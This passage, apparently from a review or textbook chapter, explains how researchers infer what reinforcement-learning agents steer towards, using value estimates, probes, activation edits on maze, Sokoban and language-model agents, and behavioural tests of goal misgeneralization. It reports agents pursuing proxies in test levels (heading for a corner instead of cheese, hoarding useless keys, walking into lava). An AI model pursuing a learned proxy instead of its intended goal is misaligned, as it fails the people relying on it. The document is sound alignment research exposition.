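An agent can also head for something its critic does not rate highly, if the critic rates the alternatives lower. In Naderi and colleagues' evaluation episodes, the Crafter agent ended 69 per cent of its lives by walking into lava. Lava gives no reward, but it ends the episode without the health penalties that come from starving. An agent with full health and no achievements left can only lose health and regain it later. If it loses a point at the next step and regains it ten steps after that, with a discount factor of 0.99, the total is $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.01$, slightly worse than the zero from lava. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for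 dying, the behaviour stopped. The critic's estimate just before the agent entered the lava was negative in about 72 per cent of cases, which fits this account, but it was zero or positive in the rest.

A planning agent makes the most direct use of a value estimate. It predicts the state $s'$ that each action would lead to and, in the simplest version, takes the action with the highest $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$. With the invented estimates for the permeable wall, staying put would score $0.999 \times 0.95 \approx 0.95$ and stepping through about 0.70. A planner with an accurate model of the wall would therefore stay. It would be steering towards the state the critic values most, even though the critic's estimate for that state was wrong.

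A DQN agent trained in the same levels might not stay, because it does not look ahead to the far side of the wall. Its estimate for moving right comes from levels where moving right near the wall led to the coin, so it could still be the highest. A tester therefore needs to know whether the values an agent compares are learned scores for its actions or predictions of where those actions lead.

### From a change in the estimate to a goal

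Suppose a careful probe shows that adding a coin raises an agent's value estimate by 0.2 across many kinds of scene. This shows that the coin itself raises the critic's reward forecast, which a correlation or a saliency map cannot show. To infer a goal from this, the tester first needs to know whether the agent uses the estimate to select its actions. If it doesn't, the tester has to make the same edit to the actor's input and check whether a coin on the left makes moves to the left more likely and a coin on the right makes moves to the right more likely. If adding the coin changes the forecast but not the actor's probabilities, the coin does not influence the agent's next move in those scenes.

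Even if the actor does respond, the coin could still be only a means to something else or a sign of it. The tester would have to check whether the agent still approaches the coin when it no longer leads to anything else, and whether it approaches the other thing when the coin is missing. The edited scenes should also be ones the network can process normally, because a critic that has never seen a level without a coin may produce an arbitrary value for one.

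A probe that finds no change can also be interpreted in more than one way. Imagine a room with five parcels, all five steps from the agent. Removing any one of them leaves the agent's value estimate at 0.59, because the agent will take another. A tester who tried this with each parcel in turn would see no change, even though getting a parcel is the agent's only goal.

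## Can changing the network's internals show what the agent steers towards?

Changing a network's internals can show what an agent steers towards if the change moves a feature's apparent location and the agent's destination moves with it. Researchers have come closest to this with a maze-solving network, where altering a single number often sent the agent to a place they chose. Most other edits show only, for example, that the agent uses a feature or follows a plan.

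### Reading a concept out and changing it

A linear probe reads a concept out of a network by computing a score for each possible answer $k$ from the activations $g$:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Training chooses the vectors $w_k$ so that the right answer gets the highest score. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and it may be there because it correlates with something else. With the closed doors, for instance, a probe could read the parcel's position from the activations of agent A, whose goal does not involve parcels, because A's network registers the flag.

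To find out whether the agent uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and watch what the agent does. One method adds the probe's own vector:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the score for answer $k$. If the later layers use the information in that form, the agent should act as though $k$ were true. If its behaviour doesn't change, the later layers may not use the information, or may get it from elsewhere in the network. If it does change, the researcher still has to check that a random vector of the same size has less effect, because any large disturbance can alter what a network does.

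### Making an agent blind to buzzsaws

The interpretability team that studied CoinRun in 2020 made this kind of change to the network's weights. Their buzzsaw feature was a direction $v$ in the activations of the third convolutional layer. They multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations that points along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They did the same for a feature that responded to enemies moving left, and then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

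| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent die far more often on buzzsaws but no more often on anything else. But buzzsaw deaths rose only about 39 per cent as much as they did when the team made buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit raised that figure to about half before the agent's other abilities suffered.

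This shows that the network uses the feature, which a probe could not show. But the CoinRun agent uses it to avoid buzzsaws, so causal use is not enough to make something a goal.

Here we can infer the feature's role from how the agent fails. Removing a coin feature would be less informative in ordinary levels, where an agent that just runs to the right gets the coin anyway.

### What moving a feature would show

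Instead of deleting a feature, a researcher can try to move it. Suppose that a network represents where an object is, and that an edit shifts this representation to the other side of the room while the picture stays the same. The result should depend on the object's role:

| Role of the object | Expected effect of moving its represented location |
|---|---|
| Target | The agent goes to the new location |
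| Hazard | The agent makes a detour around the new location but ends up where it did before |
| Means, such as a bridge | The agent tries to go by way of the new location to the same destination |
| Landmark | The destination shifts along with the landmark. If the parcel is always three squares east of a flag, the agent goes three squares east of the flag's new location |

An edit to the network's internals supports a claim about a goal if the agent goes to wherever the edited network represents the feature as being, from many starting points and by different routes. Varied starting points matter because the edit might only make the agent more likely to go left. It would then reach a target on its left but walk away from one on its right. Varied routes matter because an agent steering towards a place should go around a wall that blocks its usual path.

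Even this pattern cannot distinguish a target from a landmark in the same spot. With the closed doors, editing the network to represent the flag at the other door would send A, B and C there. With glass doors and the parcel visible, the same edit should redirect A but not B. An edit is most informative in scenes where the candidate features are already in different places.

### The cheese channels

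*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to this test. It used one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese in different positions and found that the positive activations in 11 of these channels followed it.

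They first tested these 11 channels by running the network on one maze with the channels' activations copied from another. They then checked the agent's most probable move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, that move changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11 per cent if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the agent largely through the cheese's location, though the 11 per cent suggests that they carried something else as well.

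A second comparison covered every open square in 30 mazes, with 11 other randomly chosen channels as a control. Copying the cheese channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.88 per cent on average, and copying them from a random maze changed them by 1.26 per cent. The figures for the control channels were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Only the cheese channels showed the expected difference, and it was modest.

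The researchers then tried to direct the agent to locations they chose. They set one activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that layer, to a high positive value. The agent often went past the real cheese to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited network favoured the shortest path to each square. For a path of $t$ steps, with action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves:

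$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These scores are not success rates. If the agent has a 0.695 probability of making the right move at each of 20 steps, its chance of walking the whole path without a wrong move is only about 0.07 per cent, although it can turn back after a wrong move and still arrive.

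How often the edit failed depended on the target square. For squares on the path from the start to the top right corner, the score was about 0.9, but the agent already tended to go that way. For squares 25 steps off that path, the score was below 0.3. The edit raised the score at every distance, compared with the unedited network. One of the researchers guessed, without calculating it, that the agent could be sent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time.

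Some of these failures may have come from the agent's weak interest in distant cheese rather than from a faulty edit. The agent often ignores real cheese that is far from the top right corner, and it usually went to that corner when the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other circuits for seeking cheese that they had not found.

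Judged by the pattern above, this is good but incomplete evidence that the cheese was one of the agent's targets. The agent's destination often changed with the represented location, across mazes with different layouts. But the agent always started in the bottom left, and each maze had only one route between any two squares, so the researchers could not test whether it would find a second route to the same place.

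### Did the edit change a goal or a belief?

One objection is that the cheese channels only encode where the cheese is, so altering them changes the agent's belief but not its goal. Members of the maze team have replied that a motivation has to be made of ordinary computations, and that whatever draws the agent to a place that tracks the cheese's position is part of its motivation to seek cheese.

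The objection seems right about the channels but does little to weaken the inference. Suppose someone convinces agent B that the parcel has moved, and B walks to the new place. Only B's belief has changed, but the walk is evidence that B wants the parcel. Similarly, the edited channel holds a location, and the agent's response to that location is the evidence about its goal.

Another of the team's edits also looks like a change of belief rather than of desire. They subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and in most of the mazes they inspected, the agent behaved just as it did when they hid the cheese. The vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within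 about two squares of its original position, whereas a general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. Adding the vector also did not make the agent any keener to get the cheese.

Mini and colleagues' "top-right vector" is harder to classify. It came from comparing a maze with a version that had an open path further into the corner. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, and they suggest that it raises the priority of going there. It could equally have made the network represent a path to the corner as open.

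The same ambiguity appears in a game with several targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go to the green key 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key in 52 per cent of trials.

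In normal play, the activations rise as the agent collects things. Raising them artificially seems to swap one goal for another, but it may instead make the network represent a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. According to the thesis, shifts this large may also work through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

Another edit in the thesis controlled where the agent went without revealing what it was seeking. Setting 13 of the layer's 32 channels to zero in one region of the maze reliably kept the agent out of that region, whichever object was there. A probe could identify the agent's current target from an earlier layer with 99.3 per cent accuracy, but it could have done so by detecting which keys remained in the image, since the order of collection is fixed and the remaining keys determine the next target.

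### Plans in a box-pushing game

An edit can also change an agent's route without changing its destination. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before every move.

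For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. A second set of probes predicted the agent's own movements. The probes did far better than ones that saw only the board, so the network's activations already contained much information about the agent's future moves. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

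Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The results for 200 levels of each type, with edits to the last of the network's three recurrent layers, were:

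| Edit | Probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box along the long route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random vectors varied widely between sets, but the gap is large, especially for the boxes. In the first layer, the box edit worked in only 56.2 per cent of levels, against 31.5 per cent for random vectors.

These experiments identify a plan, because the edits changed only the route and the boxes still ended up on the target squares. They also offer some indirect evidence about the goal. The edits gave a direction only at the start of the long route, and the agent found the rest of the way to a solution itself, as an agent steering towards boxes on targets would. A direct test of the goal would be to change the network's representation of where a target square is and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

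### Subgoals that a model learned by watching

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained on recordings of other agents to predict their actions. The agents, which moved through a grid world or were simulated four-legged robots, visited coloured locations in a set order. The recordings did not label the agents' destinations, but linear probes in the grid world could identify an agent's current subgoal, with increasing confidence as the agent moved. At this stage, the network encoded a belief about another agent's subgoal.

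The researchers then let the network choose the actions itself and trained a small controller for each subgoal $g$. The controller changed the activations $e$ at one layer on every step:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

Switching the controllers on in the right order made the network visit longer sequences of colours, in orders that had not come up in training. This worked best with the controller near the middle of the network, although probes could decode the subgoals all the way to the last layer. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will work.

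With a controller switched on, the network behaves as if the subgoal were its own and continues until it reaches it. But Kobayashi and colleagues had trained each controller on examples of the behaviour it was meant to produce. The controller's success therefore shows that the network can pursue a colour when steered, but doesn't show that the network was already pursuing one.

A later version of the experiment depended less on the researchers' labels. A second network learned to generate controllers without being given the subgoals. When the original network stayed fixed, the second network changed controller at almost exactly the moments when the recorded agents changed subgoal. When both networks trained together, the second network usually used a single controller for the whole sequence. The division into subgoals therefore seems to have come from the original network's training.

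### Maps and plans in a language model

Information about a goal's location can also be easier to read from a language model than to change. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations the model had before it began to reason.

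A small neural network used as a probe labelled 75.7 per cent of squares correctly in 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The recovered map was blurry, but the goal position it showed as most likely was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes were reasonable given its internal picture of the grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the recovered map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

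That conclusion needs some caution because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some errors would count as good moves even on a poor map. In the densest mazes, where usually only one move is right, the share fell to 37.4 per cent. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the recovered map did. About 87 per cent of moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the map.

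Another probe tested for plans. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore encoded a belief about where things were and a rough plan for the next few moves, but the goal itself came from the prompt.

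The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. This had no effect when they replaced activations at a single layer, at the points in the text where they had used probes to read the map. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, either for the text of the grid or for the last piece of text before the move. Replacing them for the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it does not show which internal representation the model steers by. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the maps and plans they recovered cause the model's moves.

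## What can behavioural tests show when familiar features are pulled apart?

A behavioural test can show which of two features an agent steers towards if the test puts them in different places and the agent still recognises both. The glass doors separated the flag from the parcel in this way, and researchers have done the same with corners and cheese, colours and shapes, and keys and chests. The results are more direct evidence about a goal than a saliency map or a value estimate, but an agent can still reach an object by accident, or pass one because it did not recognise it.

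### When a level separates two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal definition of a distinguishing level, where a level is one layout of the environment. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ be its return under a proxy goal $\tilde R$. The level does not distinguish the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

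$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner.

This definition suits training, where the aim is to find levels in which the reward can discourage a proxy. A tester needs something stricter. Suppose that walls cut the corner off completely. No policy can then reach it, so every policy is equally good for a mouse that wants the corner, including one that avoids the cheese. The level counts as distinguishing, but an observer who sees the mouse walk to the cheese learns little, because a mouse that wanted the corner might do that too. A tester should therefore look for levels where no policy is optimal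 for both goals:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \,\cap\, \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \varnothing$$

In practice, the agent must be able to reach both objects in the test level, and the best route to one must not pass through the other. Such a level still distinguishes only between goals the tester has thought of.

### A corner, a colour and a pile of keys

Langosco and colleagues trained several networks, including the one with the cheese channels, on mazes with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. An agent trained with the cheese always exactly in the corner ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere and went to the corner.

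They also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around that corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents became at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers, because the corner was no longer a reliable place to find cheese. This was possibly because going to the corner first barely reduced the reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that reached the cheese four steps late by doing so would still earn $0.999^4$, or about 99.6 per cent, of the reward. Training levels that separate two goals only slightly give the agent little incentive to learn the right one.

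In the corner maze, the agent could follow either an object or a position. A second experiment set colour against shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be between about 81 and 94 per cent, which is still a clear majority.

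The result shows that colour counted for more than shape in this choice, but not that the agent's goal was "yellow things". The gem differed from the original in shape and the line differed in colour, so the agent could have been drawn to yellow, or it could have failed to recognise a line that was no longer yellow. Tests with a yellow gem alone and a red line alone would help separate these explanations.

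In the third experiment, Keys and Chests, keys are a means to reward. The agent collects them in a maze and uses one to open each chest, and only opening chests is rewarded. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay reduced its discounted return. The screen also displayed the keys the agent was carrying, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened.

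Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as trying to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests and were still correlated with reward in training. An observer who had watched only the training levels would have taken the keys to be a means of opening chests, but in the test levels the agent kept seeking keys when they were no longer useful.

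### Scoring an agent on the wrong goal

A low score in a test level could mean that the agent is pursuing a proxy or that it is lost. To tell these apart, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also scores each agent using a reward for the proxy, which the agent never received in training.

The researchers built three grid-world mazes. In the first, the true goal was a piece of cheese and the proxy was the top left corner. In the second, the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The third was a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from none to all, then measured the return in ordinary levels and both the return and the proxy return in distinguishing levels.

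With standard training on randomly drawn levels, agents misgeneralized in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests unless about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The agents that missed the cheese in distinguishing levels still did well in ordinary levels and earned a high return for reaching the corner or the dish, so they could still find their way through a maze. For Keys and Chests, where a proxy reward is harder to define, the researchers recorded the average number of keys the agent carried. There are at most three chests to open, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting too many.

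Of the two cheese experiments, the dish maze gives the clearer comparison because an episode ended as soon as the mouse reached either the dish or the cheese. In the corner maze, the mouse could visit the corner and then go on to the cheese, so a high proxy return alone would not show that it preferred the corner. However, the researchers deliberately encouraged the agent to rely on the dish by marking it in six of the agent's input grids and marking the cheese in only one. The dish experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to pursue a dish, but not how often this would happen without that encouragement.

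A few distinguishing levels may not be enough. If the most an agent can earn in a level is 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, then an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most $\alpha$ on average. At 1 per cent, its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, and training may stop there. The researchers therefore also tried methods that repeatedly train the agent on levels where its regret is high, meaning its return falls far short of the best achievable. In the corner maze, all of these methods produced agents that found the cheese when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing. But the methods depend on a good estimate of the best achievable return. In Keys and Chests, one method that estimated it from the highest return seen so far did worse than standard training.

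Another of their tests shows that an agent's pursuit of cheese can depend on where the cheese is. They ran one corner-maze agent from each training condition in 122 levels that differed only in the cheese's position. Some agents collected the cheese in part of the maze and missed it elsewhere, and a few missed it only at isolated positions. Testing such an agent with the cheese in just one or two places could suggest either that it wants cheese or that it doesn't.

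### A preference over 24 objects

The gem and the line made only one pair, but Brown and Young gave each of their agents 276 pairs, which is enough to check whether its choices are consistent with one another.

Brown and Young's training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained 12 agents, each to reach a different one of the 12 objects. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in all. They left blue out of this second stage because red and blue each occupy one channel of the picture, so the results would have mirrored those for red. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. For the tests, they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 possible objects and 276 possible pairs.

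These agents had never seen more than one object in a maze, so training had never rewarded them for choosing one object over another. They could have behaved erratically, or gone to whichever object more closely resembled their latest target.

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with the Elo system, which also rates chess players. Every object gets a score $V$, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one over the other:

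$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points predicts that the agent will choose A in 64 per cent of cases, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores whose predictions best match the recorded choices. Episodes in which the agent reached neither object count too, because Brown and Young treated "no goal" as another competitor. Suppose that an agent reached A in 60 per cent of episodes, B in 20 per cent and neither in 20 per cent. A then beats both B and "no goal" by 75 to 25, and B ties with "no goal". Brown and Young shifted the scores so that "no goal" had a score of zero, so a positive score indicates that the agent tends to reach the object rather than nothing.

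A list of 24 scores can describe 276 choices well only if the choices are consistent. If an agent prefers A to B by 100 points and B to C by 100, it must prefer A to C by 200. An agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A would not fit any list. To test for consistency, Brown and Young divided each agent's pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three and predicted the choices in the fourth. The scores identified the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

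That figure is an average over a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. It leaves out pairs in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, which is sensible because with 100 episodes per pair, an agent that chose at random would often show a gap of that size. A prediction counts as correct whether the agent chose the predicted object in 60 per cent of episodes or in 99 per cent, so the figure does not mean that an agent picks its favourite object nine times out of ten.

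The accuracy is good evidence that each agent had a fairly stable ranking of objects, including ones it had never encountered. It is weaker evidence about what the ranking consists of, because a network that moved towards whatever most strongly activated its detectors for familiar shapes and colours would also have a stable ranking. Such a network would have a goal in the coarse sense used here, since it would steer towards those objects, but it might not represent any of them as worth having.

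### What guided the choices

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that shared a feature to see how much that feature contributed. The cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest, in line with the general advantage of shape over colour. The maze walls were also black, and agents trained on black objects mostly relied on shape.

Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour, which seems to conflict with Langosco and colleagues' agent choosing the yellow gem over the red line. But even among Brown and Young's agents, the preference depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young attribute the overall preference for shape to their agents' convolutional networks,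 a type of image-processing network that other researchers have found to classify pictures by shape more than by colour. Langosco and colleagues' agent also had a convolutional network, so the type of network alone does not determine which feature an agent will follow.

Agents could keep strong preferences from the first stage of training. An agent that had learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. To check this across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in the feature in question. A feature that had appeared only in the first target scored much higher than it did in agents that had never trained on it, whether or not the two targets shared another feature.

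When the targets did share a feature, the first stage limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. An agent that already heads for anything red will reach a red cross when it is the only object in the maze, so it can get the reward without learning much about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking, where an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Reversing the two training stages could also change an agent's preferences considerably if the targets shared a feature, but had no strong effect if they didn't.

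A tester should therefore find out what an agent was trained on earlier, as well as what its latest reward was for, and include those earlier targets among the test objects. The findings come from one kind of maze, one training algorithm and one network design. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, although the large number of similar agents partly makes up for that.

### Predicting preferences from training

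Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. In their model, $\phi$ is a list of an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The value of the object to the agent is

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

The ten numbers in $w$ change as the model simulates the agent's training. The matrix $S$ stays fixed and describes how readily each feature gains value and how learning about one feature affects the others. When an object is alone in a maze, the modelled probability that the agent reaches it is $1/(1+e^{-v})$. The simulated training adjusts $w$ to make reaching the rewarded object more probable, with an extra term that keeps the probability from approaching 1. The second stage starts from the values at the end of the first, so earlier preferences can persist.

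If $w$ starts at zero, training on a target $\phi_g$ gives any other object $\phi'$ a fixed share of the target's value:

$$\frac{v(\phi')}{v(\phi_g)} = \frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{T} \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot S S^{T} \phi_g}$$

With Brown and Young's fitted parameters, training the model on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63 per cent of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25 per cent. The model thus reproduces the stronger effect of the cross.

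In a demanding test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The table compares the model with simpler versions. The error measures how far the predicted frequencies were from the observed ones.

| Version of the model | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.202 |
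| Uses only the last stage | 0.264 |
| Treats every outcome as equally likely | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse, which supports the finding that early goals persist. Leaving out the order made them only slightly worse.

In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. To measure how much error this assumption adds, Brown and Young fitted scores directly to the choices of each of their agents. The error was 0.125 when each score had to be a sum of feature values and 0.092 when every object could have its own score. Some of that difference comes from fitting more numbers, but it is also consistent with an agent valuing a combination, such as a red cross, at more or less than the sum of its features' values.

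### Recognition, competence and accident

A choice between separated features is good evidence about a goal only if the agent still recognises both features in the new setting, which was in doubt for the moved coin. The size of this problem is easy to calculate. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to want coins or to want to move right, and that it runs past a moved coin. If an agent that wanted coins would have a 95 per cent chance of recognising and collecting the coin, the probability that this one wants coins falls from 50 per cent to

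$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 1} \approx 0.05$$

If the chance of recognition were only 50 per cent, the probability would fall to 0.5/1.5, or about 33 per cent, and the same behaviour would be much weaker evidence.

The easiest way to check whether an agent can recognise an object is to present the object alone. If the agent that chose the yellow gem reliably went to a red line when the maze contained nothing else, it must have been able to recognise the line. Brown and Young's comparison of each object with "no goal" is partly a test of this kind. If the agent ignored the line, the tester would not know whether it could not see the line or had no interest in it. Probing the network's activations can then help. If the activations register the line at its new position and the agent still goes past it, the network has detected the line, although later layers might not use the information.

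A sound test also needs evidence that the agent is competent in the new setting. A high proxy return provides this, but only for a proxy that the tester has thought of. Langosco and colleagues proposed a more general measure, which compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent was heading for some square in the grid, and the second is that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to the kind of square in front of it. The measure compares the probability of the path under each explanation, averaged over all possible target squares for the first and all possible rules for the second.

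They tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led to the target's old position after the target had moved, heading for a square was about 8 million times as probable an explanation as following a rule. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability that the agent was heading for a square was about 7 per cent, assuming both explanations started out equally likely. Because the researchers wrote the paths, the experiment tested the measure and not a trained agent. They also note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals are hard to choose.

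These tests also control for accidental contact. Researchers studying the moved coin compared the agent with one that could not see the coin. In the test with the gem and the line, Langosco and colleagues left out trials in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the yellow gem, because touching the line in those trials would not be evidence of its preference. Brown and Young's design instead places both objects at random, so an agent that merely wanders should reach each of them first about equally often. An agent that reaches one object first in 90 of 100 episodes is therefore very unlikely to be wandering. This method only compares objects, so it would not show that an agent wants either of two objects that it reaches equally often.

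### Will the agent go out of its way?

A detour to an object is strong evidence that the agent did not reach it by accident, and it can also indicate how much the object matters to the agent. In the comments on *Team Shard Status Report* (Udell, 2022), a member of the alignment research group described in the post proposed a test using several things that had gone together with reward in training. The tester places them so that going to one takes the agent away from another, then moves one closer to see whether the agent changes its route. If the agent gives up time or reward to reach a thing, it must care about that thing to some extent.

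Suppose that a parcel is 10 steps away, and that a detour to a coin would take the agent to the coin in 5 steps and to the parcel in 16. Let the parcel be worth 1 to the agent and the coin $c$, and suppose that it discounts both by 0.95 per step. The detour is worthwhile if

$$0.95^{5}\, c + 0.95^{16} > 0.95^{10}$$

which holds when $c$ is greater than about 0.20. If the agent makes this detour, the coin is worth at least a fifth as much to it as the parcel. If it refuses but accepts a detour that delays the parcel by only two steps, with the coin still five steps away, $c$ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. By varying the distances, a tester can estimate a rate of exchange instead of merely recording a preference.

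The researcher who proposed the test added that an agent would never take a detour to reach something it did not value at all, which seems too strong. An agent might take one because it has mistaken the thing for something else, as when the agent in Keys and Chests chased the pictures of keys it already had. It might also visit a landmark to find out where the parcel is. For a detour to show that an agent values something, the agent must also give up something it cares about. Collecting extra keys in Keys and Chests reduced the agent's return as the designers calculated it, but the agent had never trained in levels where collecting every key wasted time, so it may not have given up anything it cared about.

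Udell's post describes a similar experiment in Minecraft. An OpenAI agent had learned to make a diamond pickaxe, which normally requires making a series of simpler tools first. When another researcher gave the agent diamonds at the start, it still began by punching trees and making basic tools. Udell took this as some evidence that the agent had come to value the intermediate steps, but pointed out that training had rewarded those steps directly and that the agent might simply have been incompetent. Gathering wood was also still necessary, because a diamond pickaxe has a wooden handle. The supply of diamonds only removed the need for the tools normally used to obtain them.

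A commenter on the post suggested that agents like these may be collections of rules of the form "if A, do B", which they keep following after the situation has changed, and may not want diamonds or coins at all.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists test for that possibility in animals using outcome devaluation. In a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson, rats learned to press a lever for food. The researchers then made the food unattractive by pairing it, away from the lever, with an injection that caused nausea. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than rats whose lever had produced a different food. No food arrived during this test, so the rats could not have learned during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined their knowledge of which food the lever produced with their knowledge of what that food was now worth,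 whereas a rat pressing purely out of habit would have carried on as before.

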